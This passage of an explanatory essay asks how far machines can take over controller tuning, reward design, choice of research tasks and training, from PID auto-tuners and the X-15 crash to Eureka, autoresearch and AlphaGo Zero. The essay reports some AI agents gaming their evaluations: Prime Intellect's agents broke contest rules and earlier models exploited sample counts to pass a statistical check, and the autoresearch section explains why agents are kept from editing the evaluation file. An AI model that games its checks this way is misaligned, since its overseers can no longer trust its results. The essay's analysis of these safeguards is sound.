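A computer can find the best gains for a given criterion, but someone has to choose the criterion and decide how much safety margin to keep. Åström and Hägglund's slides show how much the criterion matters for one example plant. One set of gains has the highest integral gain that their stability limits allow, and another minimises the total absolute error after a disturbance. That error is 3.0 with the first set and 2.2 with the second. Engineers have also written better tuning rules than the original Ziegler–Nichols ones, which Åström and Hägglund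 think performed poorly.

Manufacturers can make most of these choices in advance. For typical processes, they can design a relay tuner with no parameters for the user to set, so a few engineers choose the rule and the size of the push for every customer.

### How well factories tune their loops

Åström and Hägglund's "educated guess" is that companies install billions of PID loops each year. Nobody could tune that many carefully by hand. Their slides summarise several industrial surveys. Bill Bialkowski, a consultant to the Canadian pulp and paper industry, found that half of the loops worked well, a quarter were ineffective and a quarter were dysfunctional. He attributed about 30% of the problems to bad tuning, 30% to valves and actuators and 20% to poor system design. In 1993 David Ender of Techmation, a company that sold tuning tools, reported that more than 30% of installed controllers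 were in manual mode and that more than 30% of loops made short-term variation worse. About a quarter still had their default settings.

The slides give no sample size for either survey, and both men worked for companies with an interest in finding faults. The surveys with known samples recorded controller types, not how well the controllers were tuned. Desborough and Miller of Honeywell (2002) looked at more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, and found that 98% of the regulatory ones used PID feedback. A 2016 study of 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong found that 94.4% of the controllers were PI and 3.7% were PID.

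The figures on tuning quality are rough and mostly about 30 years old, but they suggest that the alternative to automatic tuning was often no tuning at all. A quarter of Ender's loops still had the controller's default settings. By 2011 all the major suppliers offered auto-tuning, but someone still has to notice that a loop is performing badly and start the auto-tuner, and if the cause is a sticking valve, changing the gains won't repair it.

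### Controllers that never stop tuning

Unlike an auto-tuner, which stops once it has found its gains, an adaptive controller keeps adjusting them while it runs, which suits a plant that changes. The American X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s flew both in thick air, where a small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply, and at altitudes where those surfaces had almost no effect, so no fixed gains would have suited the whole flight. For the third X-15, Honeywell built a controller called the MH-96, which kept the gain as high as was usable throughout the flight. It raised the gain until the control surfaces trembled slightly, then lowered it when the trembling passed a certain level. An engineer using the Ziegler-Nichols method does much the same by hand. Honeywell's designers chose the level of trembling and the highest and lowest gains.

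The MH-96 had worked on dozens of flights before 15 November 1967. During the climb that day, an electrical disturbance affected the controls, and near the top of the flight the plane's nose drifted away from its direction of travel. The pilot, Michael Adams, seems to have misread an instrument and steered the nose further off. The plane went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It recovered, but then began pitching violently up and down. The air was thickening quickly, so the gain needed to fall, but the control surfaces were swinging back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, which kept the MH-96 from reducing the gain. The plane broke up, and Adams was killed.

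The MH-96 chose its own gains by a rule that its designers had fixed, and the rule failed in conditions they hadn't provided for. A pilot couldn't have done the tuning instead, because there were only a few seconds in which to reset the gains. Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky re-examined the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). Using simulations, they argued that a later kind of adaptive controller, designed around a mathematical proof of stability, could have kept the aircraft under control. On their account, the remedy was a better tuning rule, which people still had to find.

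### When an expert can recognise good control but not define it

Automatic tuning needs a measure of success, and sometimes nobody can write one down. An engineer tuning a self-driving car's predictive controller has to set weights on speed, comfort, steering effort and distance from the kerb, as well as how far ahead the controller plans. She may recognise a good ride by feel without being able to state the weights behind it.

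In *Preference-based MPC Calibration* (2021), Mengjia Zhu, Alberto Bemporad and Dario Piga ask the expert only to compare responses. The program runs the controller with two settings, and the expert says which response she prefers. The program then fits a scoring formula that agrees with her answers so far. Next, it proposes a setting that either scores well on the formula or is far from any she has seen, in case the formula is wrong there. She compares the new response with the best one so far, and the process repeats. The paper reports near-optimal results on a chemical reactor and a self-driving vehicle after a limited number of experiments.

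The program chooses all the numbers here, but the expert still evaluates the results. She may have less to evaluate as tuning is repeated, because a formula learned from one expert and one car might work for every car of the same model, though it would still reflect her taste.

### Learning systems that tune themselves

In machine learning the measure of success is often easy to compute. In *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), Yutian Chen, Aja Huang and colleagues describe an early success in tuning the many hyperparameters of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the win rate depends on the hyperparameters, and tries settings where the predicted win rate is high or the prediction is uncertain. Before the 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, a round of this tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate against its earlier version from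 50% to 66.5%. The rules of Go determine who wins, so the developers didn't need to define good play.

AI agents can change more than a list of numbers. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released a small program that lets a coding agent improve the training of a small language model. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the work between three files:

| File | Contents | Who edits it |
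|---|---|---|
| prepare.py | Data, evaluation and fixed constants | Nobody |
| train.py | The model, the optimiser and the training loop | The agent |
| program.md | Instructions for the agent | The person |

The agent changes train.py, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise goes back to the previous version. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Karpathy tells users to "disable all permissions", so nobody approves the individual steps.

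The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on, and lower is better. In one overnight session, the agent lowered it from 0.9979 to 0.9697, about 2.8%. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that, in a longer test, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. This is good evidence that the improvements were real, because some of the hundreds of changes tried on the same test will score well by luck, and lucky changes wouldn't be expected to help a different model.

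Nobody edits prepare.py. *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) explains that an agent that could change the evaluation could raise its score without improving the model, as in the delivery company's zero-kilometre test. Karpathy thinks the method will work for "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", but people have to supply that metric.

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning. He replied that one of its older methods, automatic search over network designs, was "totally useless by comparison". Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the older methods on Karpathy's task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave each method 24 hours of training time and ran it three times from different random starting points. Most methods could change only 14 settings, while some agents could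 rewrite the code.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Agent using a mid-sized open model | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using the same open model | Any training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 |
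| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

TPE, a conventional optimiser, estimates where good and bad settings cluster and samples where the good ones are denser. CMA-ES, another conventional optimiser, samples from a cloud of promising settings, then moves and reshapes the cloud according to the results. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents don't beat the best classical methods. But the gap between the strongest agent and TPE was 0.0002, and each method's own results varied by around ten times that, so a tie seems a fairer description. Anthropic has also released stronger models since.

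The best result came when CMA-ES ran the search and the language model could override it on 30% of the trials. In one case CMA-ES proposed processing 61 examples at a time, and the model changed this to 64 because graphics chips work best with powers of two, a fact CMA-ES could not take into account. But when a mid-sized model took 80% of the trials, the results were worse than with CMA-ES alone.

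No person took part in any of these searches while they ran, but Ferreira and colleagues had first set the range for each of the 14 settings by hand, such as 4 to 24 layers for the network's depth. An agent that can rewrite the code doesn't need those ranges, so stronger models can take over this choice too.

People have still had to step in during longer searches. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, mainly by changing the optimiser and its settings. They did about 10,000 runs and reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. One agent kept stopping to ask for instructions and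 was idle for about 22 hours of its first session.

A later experiment by the same company, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, replaced most of this supervision with a rulebook, a standard prompt and a program that checks each claimed record. Eighteen models made 153 runs without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reduced this to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the best human claim of 2,600. No run produced a fundamentally new method. The researchers had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the random variation between runs, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the variation itself instead. People still had to protect the scoring rules, and they included the checker because models in earlier experiments had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

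### AI agents that design controllers

Language models now also set the numbers that control engineers use to express priorities. *GA-Agent* (Narimani and Emami, 2026) tunes PID gains with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and recombines the best candidates. The algorithm minimises a weighted sum of tracking error, settling time, overshoot and effort, and engineers usually adjust the weights by trial and error. In GA-Agent, a language model compares the result of each search with the user's targets, then changes the weights and the range of gains for the next search. It met the targets on all eight simulated plants, usually within three searches. The user still sets the targets, such as the longest acceptable settling time, and the weights are only a way to reach them.

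Wang and colleagues' AI Control Scientist starts at an earlier stage, with a request in plain language. Its modelling agent checks that the requirements don't conflict, its coding agent revises the controller code until the code passes a check of its syntax and control theory, and its tuning agent uses an ordinary optimiser to search for the gains in a simulator.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 300 simulated systems, 50 of each kind. They compared it with ControlAgent, an earlier system built on a language model, and PIDtune, a conventional tuning tool. A controller passed if it met every requirement. "Order" in the table is the number of quantities needed to describe the plant's state, such as position and speed.

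| Simulated systems | AI Control Scientist | ControlAgent | PIDtune |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, stable | 98% | 98% | 56% |
| Second-order, stable | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| First-order, unstable | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Second-order, unstable | 90% | 74% | 12% |
| With a time delay | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Higher-order | 74% | 54% | 50% |

The advantage over ControlAgent is mostly on the two hardest kinds of system. The pass rate on those fell sharply when the researchers removed the numerical optimiser and let the language model pick the gains directly. The comparison with PIDtune is less informative, because PIDtune apparently had one attempt at each system while the agents could revise theirs.

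The paper says that its system performs about as well as human experts, but the experiments it reports involved no human engineers and used only simulated plants. In one example, the request allowed the plant 5.3 seconds to settle, roughly how long it takes by itself. The finished controller settled it in 0.1 seconds. By a rough calculation, moving the plant that quickly takes a command several hundred times larger than the one that holds it at its target. Few real motors or valves have that much in reserve. A human engineer would probably have asked about the actuator, but the final checklist covers overshoot, settling time and remaining error, not the size of the command.

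The review *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as aids that extend what control engineers can do, "not as replacements". That already seems too cautious for choosing gains in a simulator, but it is more accurate for finding out what a real plant can tolerate.

### Do the no-free-lunch theorems require people?

There is a mathematical argument that tuning always depends on human assumptions. It is based on *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), in which David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well on average across every possible relation between settings and results.

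For example, suppose a controller has three possible gains, low, medium and high, and each either works or fails. There are eight possible patterns, and each gain works in four of them. If all eight are equally likely, a failure doesn't change the odds for the other gains, so the order in which the tuner tries them makes no difference. Any method that doesn't repeat a gain finds a working one within two attempts in six of the eight patterns.

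Real plants are more regular. Suppose that at least one gain works, and that if both low and high work, medium does too. This rules out two patterns. The medium gain works in four of the remaining six, while low and high work in three each, so it is better to try the medium gain first.

The theorem implies that a tuner won't beat random guessing on average unless some patterns are more likely than others and the tuner's method suits those patterns. It doesn't imply that a person has to supply knowledge of those patterns for each plant, or at all. The relay tuner relies on the assumption that plants smooth out fast ripples, which Åström and Hägglund needed to make only once. The language model that changed 61 to 64 had learned about graphics chips from its training data. A program could also learn which gains tend to work from thousands of earlier tuning jobs. This approach assumes that the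 next plant resembles the previous ones, but engineers who rely on experience make the same assumption.

The theorem also has no bearing on who chooses the objective, because it compares ways of searching for a good result after someone has defined "good".

### What is left, and how to test it

Machines can now calculate the gains of an ordinary control loop, readjust them within limits as the plant changes, and choose hyperparameters wherever a program can score the result quickly. In simulation they can also choose the type of controller. People still decide what counts as well tuned, limit how far a search may disturb a working plant, and repair the valves. This fits the moderate case for automation, in which people hand over everything except the outermost evaluator.

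It is less clear how far the recent results apply to physical plants, where experiments are slow and mistakes cost money. Karpathy's agent needed 700 experiments to find 20 improvements. The auto-tuner on the distillation column took six hours to run one experiment, and at that rate 700 would take 175 days. An agent on a real plant would have to learn mostly from a simulator or past records, which may not include the sticking valve.

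A randomised trial could settle the question. The plant's managers would write down each loop's requirements in advance, including limits on effort and wear. They would then randomly assign each loop to an experienced engineer, a standard auto-tuner or an AI agent, and run the loops for a year to include seasonal changes and wear. Inspectors who didn't know how each loop had been tuned would judge whether it met its requirements. If half of the loops worked well in one group, as in Bialkowski's survey, and 65% in another, about 170 loops per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By his count, an average paper mill has 3,000 to 5,000 loops, so one mill would have enough, but several would be better because loops in the same mill affect each other.

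The trial should also record every hour people spend on each loop, including time spent writing the requirements, answering the agent's questions and repairing loops that go wrong. If the agent's loops worked as well as the engineer's and people spent time only on requirements and repairs, tuning would no longer need people. It would still need them if operators kept switching the agent's loops to manual, as they had with almost a third of the controllers in Ender's survey.

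## Can machines write the objectives?

An automatic tuner needs a measure of success before it can start, and people have usually supplied it. This means deciding which task is worth doing, such as driving a passenger to the station, and turning that task into a formula that a learning system can maximise. Language models have become good at writing these formulas, which people do surprisingly badly. It is less clear whether machines could choose the tasks, or whether people would let them.

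### What goes wrong with handwritten rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines 19 papers in which a program learned to drive, usually in a simulator. It covers ten in detail, with help from those papers' authors, and introduces eight checks for a reward function.

| Check | Warning sign | Papers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The formula rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 |
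| Preference order | It scores a clearly worse trip above a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | It accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained cars earn points by behaving badly | No blatant cases |
| Missing outcomes | It ignores something that matters, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the formula until the trained car drove well | 8 of 8 |
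| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

Designers are tempted to use shaping, which adds points for habits that usually help, such as steering straight or staying in lane. A trip takes thousands of steps, and a program that gets points only on arrival may never learn how to earn them. But sometimes the habit is wrong, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Mathematicians have proved that some ways of adding these points don't change which behaviour is best, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail came with that guarantee.

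The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how the preference check works. At each step the car receives

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Here Δd is progress towards the destination in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is new collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms measure how much more of the car is on the pavement (Δs) or in the opposite lane (Δo). Knox and colleagues added up the rewards for a route of one kilometre at 60 km/h:

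| Trip | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| It drives halfway, swerves into the other lane and wrecks itself | 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 | 501 |
| It arrives safely | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |

Under this formula, a car that crashes halfway through every trip scores higher than one that never leaves its parking space. The formula deducts as many points for wrecking the car as for losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Seven of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could make this calculation had the same fault.

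A penalty of just over 501 points would make parking score higher than a certain crash, but driving would still score higher than parking if the car crashed on every second trip. To keep the car parked unless it could complete at least 999 trips for every crash, the penalty would have to be about a million points. The phrase "drive safely" doesn't specify whether 999 is the right number, so whoever writes the formula partly decides what is worth doing.

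The risk check works backwards from the formula to the number of crashes it accepts. In a paper on crossing intersections, a crash scores −10.1, waiting until time runs out scores −1 and crossing safely scores 0.8. If p is the share of safe crossings at which driving is exactly as good as waiting, then

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

and p is about 0.835. The formula therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. None of the nine reward functions required a car to be safer than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by a rough estimate of that group's crash rate. One of the nine was for a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.

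Designers have a reason to keep penalties mild, because a program that has just started learning crashes constantly, and a large penalty can teach it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. The papers describe research projects, so they don't show what rewards companies used for cars that now carry passengers. Still, most of the papers came from leading conferences and journals, and a few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the faults.

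Other problems are harder to fix. Suppose a designer awards points in proportion to the distance covered. One car always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both earn the same average score, but most commuters would much prefer the second car.

### Trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning specialists, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

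Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do this for an hour each. They used a version of the grid from Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiment, where an agent has to find food but can't eat while thirsty. The goal was for the agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Every learning algorithm on offer could succeed with one point whenever the agent wasn't hungry and nothing otherwise, but 97% of the participants added hints.

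More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best strategy was not the one they wanted. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best strategy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though its ranking of the states looks sensible. An agent that keeps drinking at the water collects 0.3 on most steps. If it leaves for the food, it may get thirsty on the way and lose a point on every step until it is back at the water.

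Most participants (83%) reasoned as this one did, by asking how good each state was. But a learning algorithm maximises total reward over time, so a small reward the agent can collect indefinitely may outweigh a large one that takes effort to reach.

People who design a reward by trial and error also fit it to the algorithm they happen to be using. In a separate computer experiment, the same reward function led to a score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

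The study used one toy problem and counted some people as experts because they had passed a course. People with more time and experience would probably do better, but most real tasks involve more than four numbers.

Machines could make allowances for these mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a machine should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, taking account of the situations the designer had in mind. If it reaches a type of terrain the designer never considered, it can choose a cautious plan instead of following the formula. The grid experiment supports this approach, since 83% of participants wrote rewards that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% wrote rewards that also worked when the two were in opposite corners.

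### How language models write rewards

A program called Eureka automated the trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
2. A learning algorithm trains a simulated robot with each reward.
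3. A success measure, F, scores the trained robots.
4. Eureka keeps the best reward and gives GPT-4 a summary of the score and of how each part of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions, and the process repeats.

The summary helps because a score alone doesn't show why a reward failed. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target angle. GPT-4 changed a number in the term for the angle, rewrote the term for the distance between the fingertips and the object, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. Eureka ran the whole search five times, with five rounds in each, and could try up to 400 rewards per task.

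Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including walking robots, a quadcopter and pairs of robot hands. They compared its rewards with those the tasks' designers had written for the benchmarks. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 24 tasks, or 83%, with an average improvement of 52%. The training settings favoured the human rewards, since the benchmarks' developers had tuned the settings to suit them. However, Eureka could test hundreds of candidates against the same measure used in the comparison, and it isn't clear how many the human designers tried.

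*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved on Eureka's search for rewards. Eureka builds only on its latest best reward and discards most of the others. RF-Agent keeps every reward in a tree, each branching from the one it revised. It chooses which branch to extend by balancing high-scoring branches against less explored ones. The language model then writes a new reward by changing the structure or weights of the existing one, combining it with other good rewards, using the branch's history or trying something deliberately different.

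The researchers used 17 simulated tasks. On the first seven, each automated method could try 80 rewards, and the score below is 0 for training on the success measure alone and 1 for the human-written reward. The last column is recalculated from the published results without one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer.

| Reward written by | Average, seven tasks | Average without the drawer |
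|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1 | 1 |
| Eureka with GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| REvolve with GPT-4o | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent with GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

REvolve, another automated method, keeps a population of reward functions and recombines them. REvolve, RF-Agent and Eureka all beat the human experts on average, but much of the advantage comes from the drawer task, where the human reward hardly worked. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63.

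The other ten tasks required two robot hands, for example to unscrew a bottle cap, and Gao and colleagues used only the smaller model. RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the human-written rewards where those worked well, while Eureka and REvolve did less than half as well on several tasks. All the automated methods did well where the human-written rewards worked badly. The language models used are now old, so the results probably understate what current ones can do.

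### The measure that people still write

In both Eureka and RF-Agent, people wrote F, the measure used to compare candidate rewards. For the two-handed tasks, F records whether the robot succeeded. For a four-legged robot called Ant, it is forward speed. A record of success is often too sparse to learn from, because an untrained robot almost never unscrews a bottle cap by accident. The language model therefore writes a more detailed reward that leads the robot towards success, and the search keeps the reward that scores highest on F.

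Some newer methods do not use F during the search. *RDA*, a method compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, has a vision-language model (one that can interpret images) estimate how fully a robot completed its task from frames of a video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also introduces ERA-U, which adds a few simple improvements. ERA-U had no access to the benchmark's score, but it ranked above all but one of the published methods that used it. For these tasks, people needed to provide a description in words but not a formula for success.

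The researchers still needed the benchmark's score to find out that ERA-U worked, and a model that judges from video can miss things. When two of the researchers rated videos, their ratings of success correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 on simple arm movements, but at only 0.36 on tasks such as bathing a patient. Viewers can't easily see how hard a robot presses on someone's skin. The model also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people had to notice this and render the clips again.

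Handwritten measures of success can be wrong too. Nine of 67 trained policies for a simulated humanoid earned at least 75% of the available reward, but raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs to see what else would score well on walking and crawling. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards, the other made it rock in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies.

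Checking a measure of success eventually requires asking somebody what they want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between behaviours. It warns that the score may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes. Even a perfect reward function would not be enough if training produced a system that pursued something else.

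### Who makes the decisions in coding sessions

Coding agents provide some evidence about who chooses the tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used its agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and classed each as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

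The figures support the idea that people choose what to build and the agent chooses how. But "planning" includes both choices of task, such as building a payroll program, and choices of method, such as storing its records in a database. The average also doesn't show how important each decision was. A user who makes only the first decision in a session may still determine everything that follows. It is hard to say who made the decision when Claude suggests three plans and the user picks one.

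The classifier is also hard to check. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions and were consistent with automatic records, such as whether any code had changed, but those records can't show who made a decision. Many sessions were too long and complicated for human labels to be a reliable standard.

The study's biggest limitation is that it covers only interactive use, in which a person types requests and reads the replies. Anthropic says non-interactive use, such as programs that start the agent automatically, is a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer decisions during those sessions, so the 70% figure can't be applied to coding agents in general. Even an automated session may carry out a task that somebody chose months earlier, but that choice wouldn't appear in the transcript.

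Users who understood the subject got more from the agent. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge, after adjusting for the kind of work and its value. Anthropic suggests that a shrinking advantage would be a sign that models were beginning to supply the judgment users now bring.

### Choosing the next research step

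Anthropic has also tested the narrower judgment of what to try next in an investigation. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic researchers reviewed real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which staff were working on open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. They found 129 moments when the person had taken a detour that delayed the work. They showed several Claude models the session up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which had seen how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea.

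Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the first result as Claude having "matched" the human's judgment, but the 51% is how often Claude's suggestion was better.

The test used only moments when Anthropic's staff had chosen badly, so these numbers don't show that Claude has better research judgment than they do. On another 127 moments when the person's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say how common detours are, but if one decision in five were a detour and the rest were strong, a model that beat the person on 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong decisions would do better about 29% of the time overall.

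The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. But the judge was another Claude and may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. It also had the outcome of the person's choice, but could only predict the outcome of the model's.

In every case, a person had already decided what to investigate. The same is true of an experiment that Anthropic describes as an open-ended research project. Claude agents tried to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor, and recovered 97% of the performance lost by not having correct answers to train on. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic says Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose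 goals, but thinks models may acquire this kind of judgment as they have other skills.

### Ability or ownership?

People might choose the tasks because machines would choose badly, or because the purposes are theirs. In the second case, they would have a reason to keep choosing even if a machine were better at it.

The figures on execution fit the first explanation. People have let Claude choose files and commands because it does this well and they don't much care which files it edits. They will probably let Claude make some planning decisions too, including many choices of which experiment to run next.

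The advantage of knowledgeable users is harder to interpret. One of Anthropic's examples is an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a program must enforce when it reconciles her accounts. Some of those rules are general accounting knowledge, which a model could learn. Others may depend on how her company works, and a model could follow them if it had the company's records. Her knowledge of these rules therefore doesn't show that she has to choose the task. But whether the company should spend money on the program depends on what its owners want.

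People already hire experts who know more than they do. Someone having a house built leaves the strength of the beams to an engineer, but still decides whether to build and how many bedrooms to have. The engineer might have excellent opinions on both questions, but the client will live in the house and pay for it. This suggests that better machines wouldn't by themselves lead people to give up their larger choices. It also suggests that Anthropic's proposed sign, a shrinking advantage for knowledgeable users, would show only that people no longer needed to bring expertise, since they might still be choosing every task.

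An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would recruit people who each run a small project of their own and are paid to manage another for a stranger. An AI system would have access to the same messages, records and budgets. For several months, the person and the system would each choose half of the tasks, and the projects' owners would rate the results. Owners would probably favour their own ideas, so a higher rating for the system's choices would be convincing. The researchers would then show the participants these ratings and offer to let the system choose all the tasks from then on.

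If people had been choosing only because machines did it worse, they would hand over both projects. If ownership was the reason, they would hand over the stranger's project if the stranger agreed, but keep choosing for their own, even with evidence that this would leave them less satisfied. If they kept both, distrust of the system or fear of blame would be a likelier explanation. The researchers should offer small and large choices separately, because someone might let a machine decide which fault to repair next but not whether to close the business. According to the regress argument, a person who handed over even that decision would still have to give the system some standard for making it.

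## Does training still need people?

Once someone has chosen a task and a way to score it, the system still has to learn. Researchers have announced programs that learned "without human knowledge" or from "zero data", and AI companies now publish figures on how much of their model-building AI does. These claims are easier to judge if training is divided into six parts:

- **Data:** the examples or experience the system learns from
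- **Tasks:** the problems it practises on
- **Learning algorithm:** the procedure that turns experience into changes in the system, including its settings
- **Compute budget:** how many chips the training may use, and for how long
- **Evaluator:** the test that decides whether one result is better than another
- **Decision to stop:** the judgement that the system is good enough or has stopped improving

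Claims that a system trained without people usually concern one or two of these parts.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating the moves of strong human players. A year later Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It never saw a human game. It learned by playing itself:

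1. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move, along with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. Before each move, a search program uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations. It then produces its own move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because they take the likely replies into account.
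3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, choosing its moves from π. The rules determine the winner, which the program records as z = +1 or −1.
4. Training changes the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The better network then guides the next round of searches.

The quantity that training minimises in the last step is

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where the sum covers all the moves a, and a small extra term keeps the network's weights from growing too large. If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred.

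AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random weights, so its early play is nearly random. Each game still has a winner, and the network can start learning from that result. After three days of training and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had learned partly from human games.

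Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. For Go, the program's own games were better training data than human games.

The method nevertheless relied on people more than the paper's title suggests. The researchers gave the program the rules, including how to score a finished game, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They designed the network, wrote the learning algorithm and set a schedule for lowering the learning rate. Bayesian optimisation tuned the search settings, but people decided how much computing power to use and when to stop.

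The program relied heavily on the rules, which supplied two of the six parts. They let it generate as much data as it had time for, and they served as a perfect evaluator. Few tasks have rules like these. A program that learned to write contracts by negotiating with itself would produce plenty of contracts, but it would have no rule for judging which were good.

### A model that writes its own problems

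AlphaGo Zero generated its own data but had only one task. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent its tasks as well. The model acts as both a proposer, which writes short programming problems, and a solver, which attempts them. Each problem is built from a program, an input and the resulting output.

Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and then reverses the list. Given the input [1, 2, 3], it returns [6, 4, 2]. The proposer can make three kinds of problem by hiding a different part:

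- Hide the output, and the solver has to predict what the program will return.
- Hide the input, and the solver has to find one that gives [6, 4, 2].
- Hide the program, and the solver has to write one that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, first runs the proposed program to check that it works, gives the same result each time and uses no operations listed as unsafe. This run also produces the correct answer, so nobody has to supply one. The interpreter then checks the solver's answer by running the code again, and the solver gets a point if the answer is correct.

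The proposer needs a different reward, because it could otherwise fill the training with trivial problems or impossible ones. The solver therefore attempts each new problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

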